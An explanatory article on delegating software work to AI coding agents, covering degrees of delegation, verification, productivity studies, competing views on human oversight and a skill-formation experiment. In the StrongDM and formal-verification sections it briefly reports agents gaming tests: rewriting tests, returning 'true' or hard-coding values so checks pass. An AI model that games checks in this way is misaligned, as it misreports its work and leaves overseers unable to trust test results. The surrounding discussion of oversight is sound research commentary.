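# Delegating programming and system design to AI agents: skills, oversight and the verification of generated code

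## How programming is delegated to AI agents

A *coding agent* is an AI system that carries out a programming task by repeatedly planning, editing files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. It combines a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that open, change and execute files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. *Delegation* means giving an agent a task and letting it decide how to do it.

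Research on how people supervise machines developed around aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, which mostly carried out goals and instructions that people had spelled out. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents have more freedom in how they reach a goal. That freedom raises three research questions: whether people who delegate still learn to program and understand their own software, whether they can supervise what agents produce, and how anyone can know that the code is correct.

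### One task, from prompt to pull request

For example, a small firm might have a billing program that lists the items on each invoice but cannot add them up. A developer starts an agent in the program's folder and prompts it to add a function that totals an invoice, to apply the customer's discount and 20% sales tax, and to print the total on the PDF.

The agent first searches the files for the code that represents an invoice and the code that generates the PDF. Then it writes a plan, which might be to create one new function, call it from the PDF code and add tests. Some developers have the agent stop here so they can change the plan. Next, the agent writes the function and edits the PDF code.

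The agent then runs commands, including the program's existing *tests*, which are short pieces of code that call the program with known inputs and compare the output with an expected answer. If a test fails because, for example, the PDF code expects text and the new function returns a number, the error message goes back to the model, and the agent edits the file and runs the tests again. A chatbot that only prints code cannot run commands and use the results to make its next edit. When the tests pass, the agent adds a few of its own for the new function, runs them, and reports what it changed.

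The developer reads the report, and perhaps the code, then either asks for corrections or opens a *pull request*, a proposal to change shared code. Once a colleague accepts it, the change is merged into the program the firm uses.

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they used their usual agents on tasks from their own projects, such as fixing order-related bugs in a trading system or moving a blog to a different database. The researchers identified seven stages in the developers' work: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand (the only stage that consists of writing code oneself), and updating the guidance that the agent reuses on later tasks.

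Much of the trouble starts with the prompt, which leaves many details unspecified. The billing prompt, for example, does not state whether the discount is applied before or after tax. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the human side of coding agents, describes a "clarification spiral" in which the agent begins to build on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds a requirement, and a new misunderstanding appears.

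### Degrees of delegation

Developers reached this way of working in steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives rough dates for these steps at the company. Staff began copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and agents began editing whole files in 2025. Agents there now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. The older methods are still in use.

| Degree | What the system does | What the person does |
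|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Proposes the rest of a line or block during typing | Writes the program and takes or ignores each proposal |
| Chat | Supplies a snippet in answer to a question | Decides where the snippet belongs, pastes it and runs it |
| Agent with approvals | Plans, and proposes each edit and command | Approves or refuses each step before it takes effect |
| Agent left to run | Works through the whole loop for minutes or hours | Sets the task and judges the result |
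| Many agents at once | Works on several tasks in parallel, sometimes with one agent directing others | Divides the work, switches between agents and combines the results |

With completion and chat, the person accepts or copies in every line. An agent that asks for approval still shows someone each change. When the agent runs alone, reading the code becomes optional, and some people don't read it at all. *Vibe coding* is building software by prompting and looking at the result, without reading the code. A person can also do this with approvals switched on, by approving every change unread, so the degree of delegation is a poor guide to how much of the code anyone has read.

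People also vary how much they delegate. Wang and colleagues describe users who state a broad intention while prototyping and then step in to make a precise local change. The researchers criticise tools that treat autonomy as a single global setting. They want agents to bring important choices to the user during the work, rather than present a finished plan that the user can only accept or reject.

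How often agents finish a task without help depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research work, the share of tasks agents completed by themselves rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. Anthropic reports a 76% success rate in May 2026 on its staff's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. It used its own model to judge the sessions, and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they cannot be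 used to compare the companies' agents.

### Programming and system design

*Programming*, in the narrow sense, is writing, running and fixing code for a part of a program whose purpose someone has already decided. *System design* is choosing a program's components, the data they hold, the interfaces they use to exchange it, and the trade-offs among qualities such as speed, cost and ease of change.

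Before anyone can write the billing program's total function well, someone has to decide whether the program should store each total or recompute it whenever somebody opens the invoice. Recomputing keeps the total consistent with the listed items. But if the tax rate changes next year and the program applies the current rate, every old invoice will show the wrong total. Testing the function on today's invoices would not reveal the problem, and the firm might discover it only when thousands of invoices depend on the choice.

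Anthropic makes a similar distinction between stages of its employees' careers. A beginner carries out a task that someone else specified, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide which problems deserve work at all. Anthropic says that people can now give Claude, its family of models, a goal without specifying the method, but that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. System design requires both choosing methods and judging goals, since a good design depends on what the firm will want later.

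### The basic terms, on one small function

A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do. For the invoice function it might be: add up quantity times price over all items, subtract the discount, and add 20% tax to what remains. With quantities *q*, prices *p* and a discount *d* in euros, the total is

T = 1.2 × (Σ q·p − d).

Someone could also write this as a *formal* specification, in a language that lets a machine check code against it.

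*Verification* means establishing that code meets its stated requirements. For example, a specification might require an invoice program to subtract any discount before adding 20% tax. An invoice for €100 of goods with a €10 discount should then total 1.2 × (100 − 10) = €108. Code that adds the tax before subtracting the discount gives 1.2 × 100 − 10 = €110, so it fails. A test on a €100 invoice without a discount would miss the error, because both calculations give €120.

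*Validation* means checking whether the specification is the right one. Suppose the €10 "discount" is really a gift voucher the customer bought earlier. The firm should treat it as a payment and take it off after tax, so the customer owes €110. Code that returns €108 passes verification but is still wrong. The difference between what a person wants and what is written in the specification or prompt is the *intent gap*.

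Wang and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, to mean a user's ability to judge whether an agent's output meets the task's requirements, including unstated constraints. The narrower sense separates faults that require a change to the code from those that require a conversation with whoever runs the billing. Their paper also points out that tests an agent writes along with its code are not independent evidence of its correctness. An agent that took the discount off after tax may well write a test that expects €110, so the user has to check the test as well as the function.

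*Code review* is reading a proposed change before accepting it. A reviewer might question the order in which the code applies the tax and the discount. Review is one part of *oversight*, which covers everything people do to direct, watch, check and correct an agent's work. Oversight also includes writing a careful prompt and stopping a run that has gone wrong.

Two further terms concern what the developer knows. *Comprehension* is knowing how one program works well enough to explain, repair or extend it. A developer who can tell a customer why the invoice came to €108 comprehends the function. *Skill formation* is gaining abilities that carry over to new programs. Someone who tracks down a one-cent error may learn that computers commonly store decimal fractions inexactly and that it is safer to count money in whole cents, which will help in any program that handles money. Either can occur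 without the other. An experienced developer who accepts the agent's function without reading it doesn't comprehend it, despite having plenty of skill. A student can learn to explain the function line by line and still be unable to write the next one.

### How much code AI writes

The best-known figures come from companies that sell the tools. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, reported that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, all of it "approved by engineers". The share had been 50% the previous autumn and, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), 25% in 2024. By October, in an interview covered in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai called the number "like meaningless", saying that AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches.

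Anthropic reports that in May 2026 it could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude, up from low single digits before it launched Claude Code in February 2025. Gaps in attribution lower this figure, as does counting machine-generated files that no person typed among the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

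Figures from outside these companies are lower and older. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that attributed to AI about 29% of the Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

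These percentages don't measure delegation, because a line that a developer accepted from a completion tool and a line from an agent that ran alone for three hours can both count as AI-written. Anthropic cites a rise in GitHub commits, or saved sets of changes, from roughly one billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck inside the company.

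### How much faster developers work

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the most widely cited trial with data from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025, but the misjudgement matters more today because so much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

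METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, so the results do not establish the "18% boost" that some online posts announced.

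The design failed because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The recorded times also became less reliable because people did unrelated work while an agent ran. METR thinks the missing people and tasks were probably those with the most to gain from AI, which would make the true speed-up larger than it measured.

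Newer figures come mostly from inside the AI companies. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's output there. In October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls and because one person's gain does not carry over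 to the whole company.

After eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's data, METR estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate measures the pace of the company's research, not the speed of a programmer. Outsiders cannot check it well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

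METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports the latest randomised result, from a pilot that gave every participant AI and so avoided the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task, and METR issued it as a research note with less review than its full reports. Because it compares two models, it does not measure how much either one improves on working by hand. Success on this task was measurable by running time, whereas a developer who asks for an invoice function has to check in some other way whether the result is right.

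## Four views of what people should still do

A developer who has asked an agent for an invoice function could read the code until she understands it, test it on some invoices without reading it, or write an exact specification of the total and have a machine prove that the code meets it. Some researchers would rather change the agent so that people can direct and judge its work more easily. All four approaches have published defenses, and much of the disagreement is about facts that experiments could establish.

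### People should understand what they ship

One argument for understanding comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who held in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is what the programmers come to know, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he called this knowledge a *theory*. In this sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

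A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why the code is written as it is. When someone asks for a change, the programmer can see which existing features it resembles, and so where it belongs. A newcomer to the billing program who doesn't know that old invoices need the tax rate of their own year might delete the stored rates, thinking they duplicate the one in the settings.

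Naur's main case concerned a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a compiler, and another wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, the documentation and written discussions of the design, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored features the documentation described at length and would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it ineffective.

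Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. His evidence is a handful of cases that he or people he knew had experienced, so it shows that good documentation can fail but not how often.

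In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a second argument, about skill. She studied operators in automated plants and aircraft cockpits, and observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but an operator who only watches a machine gets less practice. In her account, knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. She warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, which their successors will not have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

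Bainbridge also doubted that people can monitor well. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions, and Bainbridge called checking them an "impossible task". *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office workers who monitor AI agents.

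The comparison with programming is limited because developers usually have more time. Bainbridge's operators may have seconds or minutes to stabilise a plant, and she noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A developer who learns that some invoices are one cent out can usually spend an afternoon studying the code. Lost skill may then delay the fix rather than cause an accident. During an outage, however, the developer faces time pressure much closer to the plant operator's.

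Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, applies Naur's argument to teams that use AI. *Cognitive Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that, by week seven or eight of building a product, could not make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. She calls this *cognitive debt*, the gap between what a team understands of its software and what it needs to understand to work on it.

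Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) separates this gap from two other problems. Technical debt is code that is hard to change, and intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while this gap and intent debt grow because AI produces code faster than people can understand it. Storey wants the team to collectively understand enough of the system to change it safely. She does not ask any one person to understand all of it, since no developer of a large system ever did, but she suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships.

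Critics replied that this describes poor engineering, which clear specifications and careful reviews would prevent. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, agrees in principle but answers that AI has changed the incentives, because new code now takes so little effort to produce that even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back to keep up with it. The student team's experience doesn't settle the question, because Storey had no comparable team working without AI, and her students had also failed to write down the reasons for their decisions, which can stall any project.

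Put together, the argument runs:

1. People will want to change and repair any program that stays in use.
2. Changing a program without damaging it takes a theory of the program.
3. Only people can have that theory, and they cannot get it from code and documents alone.
4. People build the theory, and keep the skills for repair, through the work that delegation takes away.

It follows that people who ship software must keep doing enough of that work to understand it.

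Evidence could overturn the claim that only people can have the theory. Naur argued this because nobody can write down rules for seeing that a new demand resembles an old one, just as nobody can for recognising a face or the taste of a wine. But computers now learn to recognise faces from examples, without written rules. A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill that nobody can write rules for, though this does not show that coding agents have the skill Naur described. Researchers could repeat Naur's compiler case with an agent in place of the second group, and ask the original designers to judge its changes without knowing who made them. If the agent's changes fitted the design as well as the designers' own, and still did after years of further changes, people would have much less reason to hold the theory themselves.

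### People should judge behaviour and leave the code unread

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Karpathy wrote that he accepted every change without reading it, pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and let the code grow beyond what he could usually understand. He recommended this only for "throwaway weekend projects". *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, also recommends the method only for disposable software with a limited audience.

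Some professional teams have since gone much further. StrongDM, which makes security software, set up an AI team in July 2025 under two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), Justin McCarthy, the company's technical chief, explains how the team came to trust the result. He says that agents working on long tasks used to pile up errors until the program collapsed, but that with a model Anthropic released in October 2024, long runs began to make programs more correct.

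Ordinary tests were not enough because agents took shortcuts. An agent that must make a narrow test pass can write a function that always returns "true" or rewrite the test. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, which describe what a user does with the product from start to finish, and often stored them separately from the code. Similarly, researchers who train models hold back some data so they can test a model on examples it has not learned from.

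The agents run the product through these scenarios many times, and a language model helps to judge the outcomes. The team's measure, which it calls satisfaction, is a fraction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

To allow so many runs, the team built working imitations of six outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Docs. With these imitations, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real services, and can test failures that would be dangerous to test on the real ones. StrongDM reserves human effort for stating what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole.

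A team at OpenAI worked under a similar constraint. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that over five months Codex agents wrote every line of an internal product, about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven did later. They estimated that it took a tenth of the time writing the code by hand would have taken. People may review pull requests but do not have to, and other agents do almost all the reviewing.

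These engineers still designed the system. They required each part of the product to have fixed layers, allowed code in each layer to depend only on certain others, and had automatic checks reject any change that broke these rules. They also turned users' complaints into requirements for the next version. They spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that the agents had copied from one place to another, until they wrote down their standards and had agents do the cleaning. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the experiment that is also on Fowler's site, argues that such automatic guidance should direct human input to where it matters most, and need not aim to eliminate it.

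The case for leaving code unread has these premises:

1. Owners and users care about what software does, and code is only a means to that.
2. Enough runs through realistic situations will show whether the software does what they want.
3. Agents can correct the faults that these runs expose, and the program gets better with each round.
4. Human attention is the scarcest resource, so people should spend it on setting goals and judging results.

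OpenAI's figures support the premise about attention. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is roughly 670 lines per pull request. At the reported average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, every engineer would have to fully understand about 2,300 new lines a day to follow Storey's rule, though some of those lines are documentation.

The premise that enough runs will reveal what matters is much more doubtful. A satisfaction score covers only the scenarios that a person or agent thought of. If nobody at the small firm imagines a change in the tax rate, no run will show that the billing program alters old invoices. An average can also hide a rare disaster. Security software that admits a stranger once in 1,000 runs would satisfy its user in 99.9% of them. McCarthy reports neither satisfaction scores nor a comparison of the model's judgements with those of real users. A company could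 test the premise by recording the serious faults that customers encounter over several years, then counting how many its scenarios missed and how many of those a reader of the code would have caught.

The claim that programs improve with each round also needs a longer trial. Lopopolo says the OpenAI team does not know how well the design of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years. The team's product was five months old, with hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers.

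Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that StrongDM's rules invert how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for this. Better scenario results would not answer this objection, because even if the software rarely fails, a court may have to decide who is at fault when it does.

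### People should read specifications and let machines check proofs

*Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that code meets a formal specification on every input the specification allows. A test of the billing program tries one invoice, whereas a proof covers every possible combination of quantities, prices and discounts. Programmers have rarely used the technique because proofs took so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann observes that for most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would.

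Kleppmann expects AI to change this calculation. Language models are becoming good at writing proofs, and a false step does no harm because a *proof checker*, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules, will reject it and make the agent try again. He says he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If AI can do this, he would prefer its code to handwritten code, which contains human bugs.

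Leonardo de Moura makes a broader case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026). He created Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so he has a stake in the outcome. He points out that human review has also failed seriously. Heartbleed, a bug that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review. Tests have a different weakness, because an agent can write code just to pass them. According to de Moura, a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks contains fixed values put there to pass its tests.

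Some faults hardly show in a program's output. De Moura imagines an AI rewriting a library that encrypts web traffic. The new code gives the right answers, but one step takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who timed it precisely could learn about the key. Ordinary tests would pass, and a reviewer could easily miss the problem. An attempt to prove that the running time never depends on the key would fail, which would expose the problem.

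De Moura's proposal requires people to trust very little. The proof checker would be a few thousand lines long, short enough for experts to audit completely, and other groups would write their own versions as a cross-check. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof. People would spend their time on specifications, which he considers easier to write than fast code. A slow program that is obviously correct can also serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, one program might find a customer by checking a list from the top, and the AI would write a faster search and prove that it always finds the same customer.

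His main evidence is an experiment with zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Kim Morrison, a colleague of his, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved this theorem for all data smaller than one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes), at every compression level:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

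Claude had no special training in proving theorems, and de Moura says nobody had expected this to be possible yet. He notes that zlib follows a clear written standard and is simpler than a database or a distributed system. A faster version, with its own proof, was unfinished when he wrote.

The theorem also shows how much the choice of specification matters. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation but save no space. The tests ruled that out for zlib, but someone who read only the theorem would have to notice that it does not cover size.

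The argument can be set out like this:

1. Agents write code faster than people can review it, and tests cover only some of the possible inputs.
2. AI can make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.
3. A small checker will reject invalid proofs, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. People can write and read specifications that express what they want, with less effort than reading the code would take.

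If all four hold, people can read the specification and skip the code.

How soon this becomes practical depends on how often AI-written proofs succeed. A more basic uncertainty is whether people can tell that a specification matches what they want. If the firm's €10 "discount" is really a voucher, an agent could prove that its code always subtracts the amount before tax, and customers would still get the wrong total. Kleppmann accepts that the specification will become the difficult part, and that reading one takes expertise. De Moura adds that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains decisions about values. People can inspect these decisions once they are written down, but that does not settle who should make them.

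Researchers could give some developers specifications with planted mistakes and others the equivalent code, then compare how many mistakes each group finds in the same time. If the group reading specifications found no more, proofs would still remove many bugs but would not make it safe to leave the code unread.

### Agents should become easier to direct and check

Wang and colleagues want agents that work better with people, whereas the arguments so far take agents much as they are and ask what people should do about them. They note that agents' repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real open-source projects, are consistently longer than the reference solutions, which makes them harder to check even when they work. The tasks reward an agent for solving a problem without help, so its builders have little reason to make the solution readable. Wang and colleagues propose four measures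 to give builders that incentive.

| Quality | What researchers would measure | In the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | How closely the task as the agent understood it matches what the user meant | Does the agent treat the €10 as a discount or as a voucher? |
| Steerability | How closely the agent's behaviour after a correction matches what the user wanted from it | Does "store the total" change the rest of the work in the intended way? |
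| Verifiability | How often the user's verdict on the result agrees with the truth | Does the developer reject the version that gives €110? |
| Adaptability | How much performance improves after earlier tasks | Does the agent remember next week to count money in whole cents? |

Verifiability bears most directly on whether anyone needs to read code. Suppose a person looks at an agent's output and gives a verdict *s*, "correct" or "faulty", while *y* is the true answer. Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between the two:

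V = E[A(s, y)]

Here *A* measures agreement. In the simplest case, *A* is 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong, so *V* is the share of outputs that people judge correctly. Under this definition, verifiability depends on the person as well as the agent. For example, a diagram might help a beginner reach the right verdict, while an expert would rather see the code.

However, simple accuracy can give careful and careless users almost the same score. If an agent writes 100 functions and 90 are correct, a user who accepts everything unread will give 90 right verdicts, so *V* is 0.90. A careful user might catch 8 of the 10 faulty functions and wrongly reject 5 good ones, for a *V* of 0.93. The first user let through ten faults and the second let through two. As agents improve, users' accuracy will rise even if they stop checking the code. Researchers could avoid this by scoring the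 good and faulty functions separately and averaging the two results, which gives 0.50 for the user who accepts everything and about 0.87 for the careful one. The definition allows this because it leaves the choice of *A* open.

Wang and colleagues reply to three sets of critics. One set argues that AI will soon take over coding, so research on working with people will be out of date. Wang and colleagues answer that somebody must still decide what to build, and that many such decisions depend on personal taste or on facts known only inside one organisation. People's work would move from writing code to specifying and evaluating it.

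Other critics say that experiments with people cost too much. Wang and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, including formulas for code complexity, records of what users accept in everyday work, and AI models that simulate users. This is their weakest reply, because they admit that today's simulated users behave too much alike and cooperate too readily. Such users are a poor guide to whether a tired developer will notice a wrong total.

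The remaining critics want to improve agents' abilities first and leave people's needs to product designers. Wang and colleagues respond that agents learn the behavior that training rewards. They point to the change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when OpenAI turned a research system into a capable conversation partner by training it on people's preferences.

Their case rests on four premises:

1. Agents often write working code now, and more of the trouble comes from misunderstood requests, results that are hard to judge and too little control.
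2. Changes in how agents behave and present their work can make people direct and judge it better.
3. Builders improve what they measure, and at present they mostly measure what agents achieve alone.
4. Researchers can measure work between people and agents cheaply enough to train agents on it.

Experiments could test the premise that better presentation leads to better judgement, and older research gives reasons for and against it. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. But she also suspected that people learn less from a display so clear that they don't need to think about it. Storey cites work by Shaw and Nave, which found that people who adopted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. A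 polished summary of the invoice function might therefore persuade more developers to accept the function without helping them notice the error.

Researchers could test whether training an agent to make its work easy to check helps developers catch faults. They could give developers correct and faulty results from two equally able versions of an agent, only one of which had this training. If developers caught no more faults with the trained version, the training would have failed at its main purpose.

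### The comparison with compilers

People who expect code to go unread often compare agents to compilers. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, and today almost nobody looks at the instructions a compiler produces. Kleppmann writes that, with proofs, people could ignore AI-generated code as they now ignore machine code. Wang and colleagues describe code as a language for communicating with machines that has moved from assembly to C and then to Python, and may move on to ordinary language. Communications of the ACM recalls that Karpathy called English "the hot new programming language" soon after ChatGPT appeared.

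A compiler, though, starts from a language with a fixed meaning. The expression 1.2 × (100 − 10) equals 108, and a compiler that turned it into instructions giving 110 would have a demonstrable bug. The prompt for the invoice function has no such fixed meaning, because €108 and €110 both follow from reasonable readings, depending on whether the discount is applied before or after tax.

Randomness explains less of the difference than some people think. An agent can give different code for the same prompt, but engineers could make it produce identical code every time, and it might still consistently apply discount and tax in the wrong order.

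Compilers and agents also handle gaps differently. A compiler stops with an error when a statement breaks the rules of its language. Agents, as Storey observes, accept incomplete prompts and fill the gaps with something plausible, so the user may never learn that there was a choice to make. With a compiler, programmers keep their source code and regenerate the machine instructions whenever it changes. After a typical session with an agent, the firm keeps the generated code, which the next agent edits, but the prompt, the only record of what the developer asked for, may be gone.

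The comparison works much better when people give the agent a formal specification and require a proof. The specification has a fixed meaning, and the checker verifies that this particular code meets it. But the guarantee covers only what the specification mentions. Compilers have the same limit. The definition of C does not specify how long a calculation must take, so a compiler can translate a program correctly and still make its running time depend on a secret key.

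The comparison with compilers gives little support for leaving code unread and judging it by its behaviour. Programmers trust a compiler partly because it has already compiled a huge number of other programs, whose users have exposed many of its bugs. An agent's invoice function is new, and only the firm's own use will test it. StrongDM's specifications and scenarios could in time become something like source code if the team kept them complete enough to regenerate the whole product, though they would still depend on a model's judgement of what would satisfy a user.

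### The factual questions on which the views part

Some of the disagreement concerns values, such as who should answer for software that nobody has read. The rest comes down to questions that researchers can investigate:

- **Do people who delegate keep the skill and understanding they need to step in?** Naur, Bainbridge and Storey give reasons to expect that they will not, unless they make a deliberate effort. Teams that leave code unread are betting that people will seldom need to.
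- **Can agents extend a system for years without spoiling its design?** If they can, Naur was wrong to think that only people can hold a program's theory. If they cannot, products like the one at OpenAI will become harder to change as they grow.
- **How many serious faults escape scenarios, tests and AI reviewers?** McCarthy's method depends on the number being small, while de Moura expects capable agents to produce code that passes any fixed set of tests and still fails in use.
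- **Can people recognise a wrong specification more reliably than wrong code?** Kleppmann and de Moura need the answer to be yes, for ordinary developers as well as for experts in formal proof.
- **Can a change in the agent make people's verdicts more accurate?** If it can, the research programme of Wang and colleagues would help people who read code and people who only watch it run. Otherwise the limit lies in human attention, and faster agents will strain it further.

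## Whether people learn a new language or library when AI writes the code

Developers often learn new tools on the job. When a firm adopts a new *library* (a package of ready-made code) or rewrites a program in another language, its developers learn by trying things and fixing what breaks. If AI does the trying and fixing, they may finish the task without learning anything they could use on the next one.

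*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the most direct test of this question so far. Its result was unfavourable to AI assistance, against the commercial interest of its sponsor, Anthropic. Tamkin works there, and Shen did the research on the company's fellowship programme. Participants used a chat assistant rather than an agent, and the differences between the two probably affect learning.

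### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

The library was Trio, which Python programmers use for *asynchronous* programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow. For example, a billing program might request 100 customers' addresses from a server at once, instead of waiting for each answer before sending the next request. Beginners often call an asynchronous function without the keyword "await", in which case Python prints a warning and never runs the function.

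Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had never used the Trio library. They randomly assigned half to work with AI and half without it. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside the code. The assistant could read the participant's code and write a complete, correct solution on request, but participants had to put the code into the file and run it themselves.

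Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was a function that fetched records and coped with missing ones. They then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered seven ideas from the tasks and came in three types:

- Debugging questions asked what was wrong with a piece of code.
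- Code-reading questions asked what a piece of code did.
- Conceptual questions asked about the principles behind Trio.

The researchers left out questions that required writing code, because a programmer can easily fix a syntax error with a web search or an AI query.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01). If AI made no difference to learning, chance would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in 100. The standardised effect was

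d = (mean without AI − mean with AI) ÷ standard deviation = 0.738.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the AI group did worse than about 77% of the people who worked without AI. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for how quickly each person had finished a warm-up task.

The 17% gap that Shen and Tamkin describe is a difference in percentage points, not a relative difference. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower than the other group. The published numbers don't agree exactly. A gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%, and a chart in the same summary shows about 65% for the group without AI, so the gap was somewhere between 15 and 17 percentage points.

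The AI group scored lower and was not significantly faster, finishing in about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the group without AI (p = 0.391). However, everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. AI had saved more time in an earlier pilot with 20 people, where several of those without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment.

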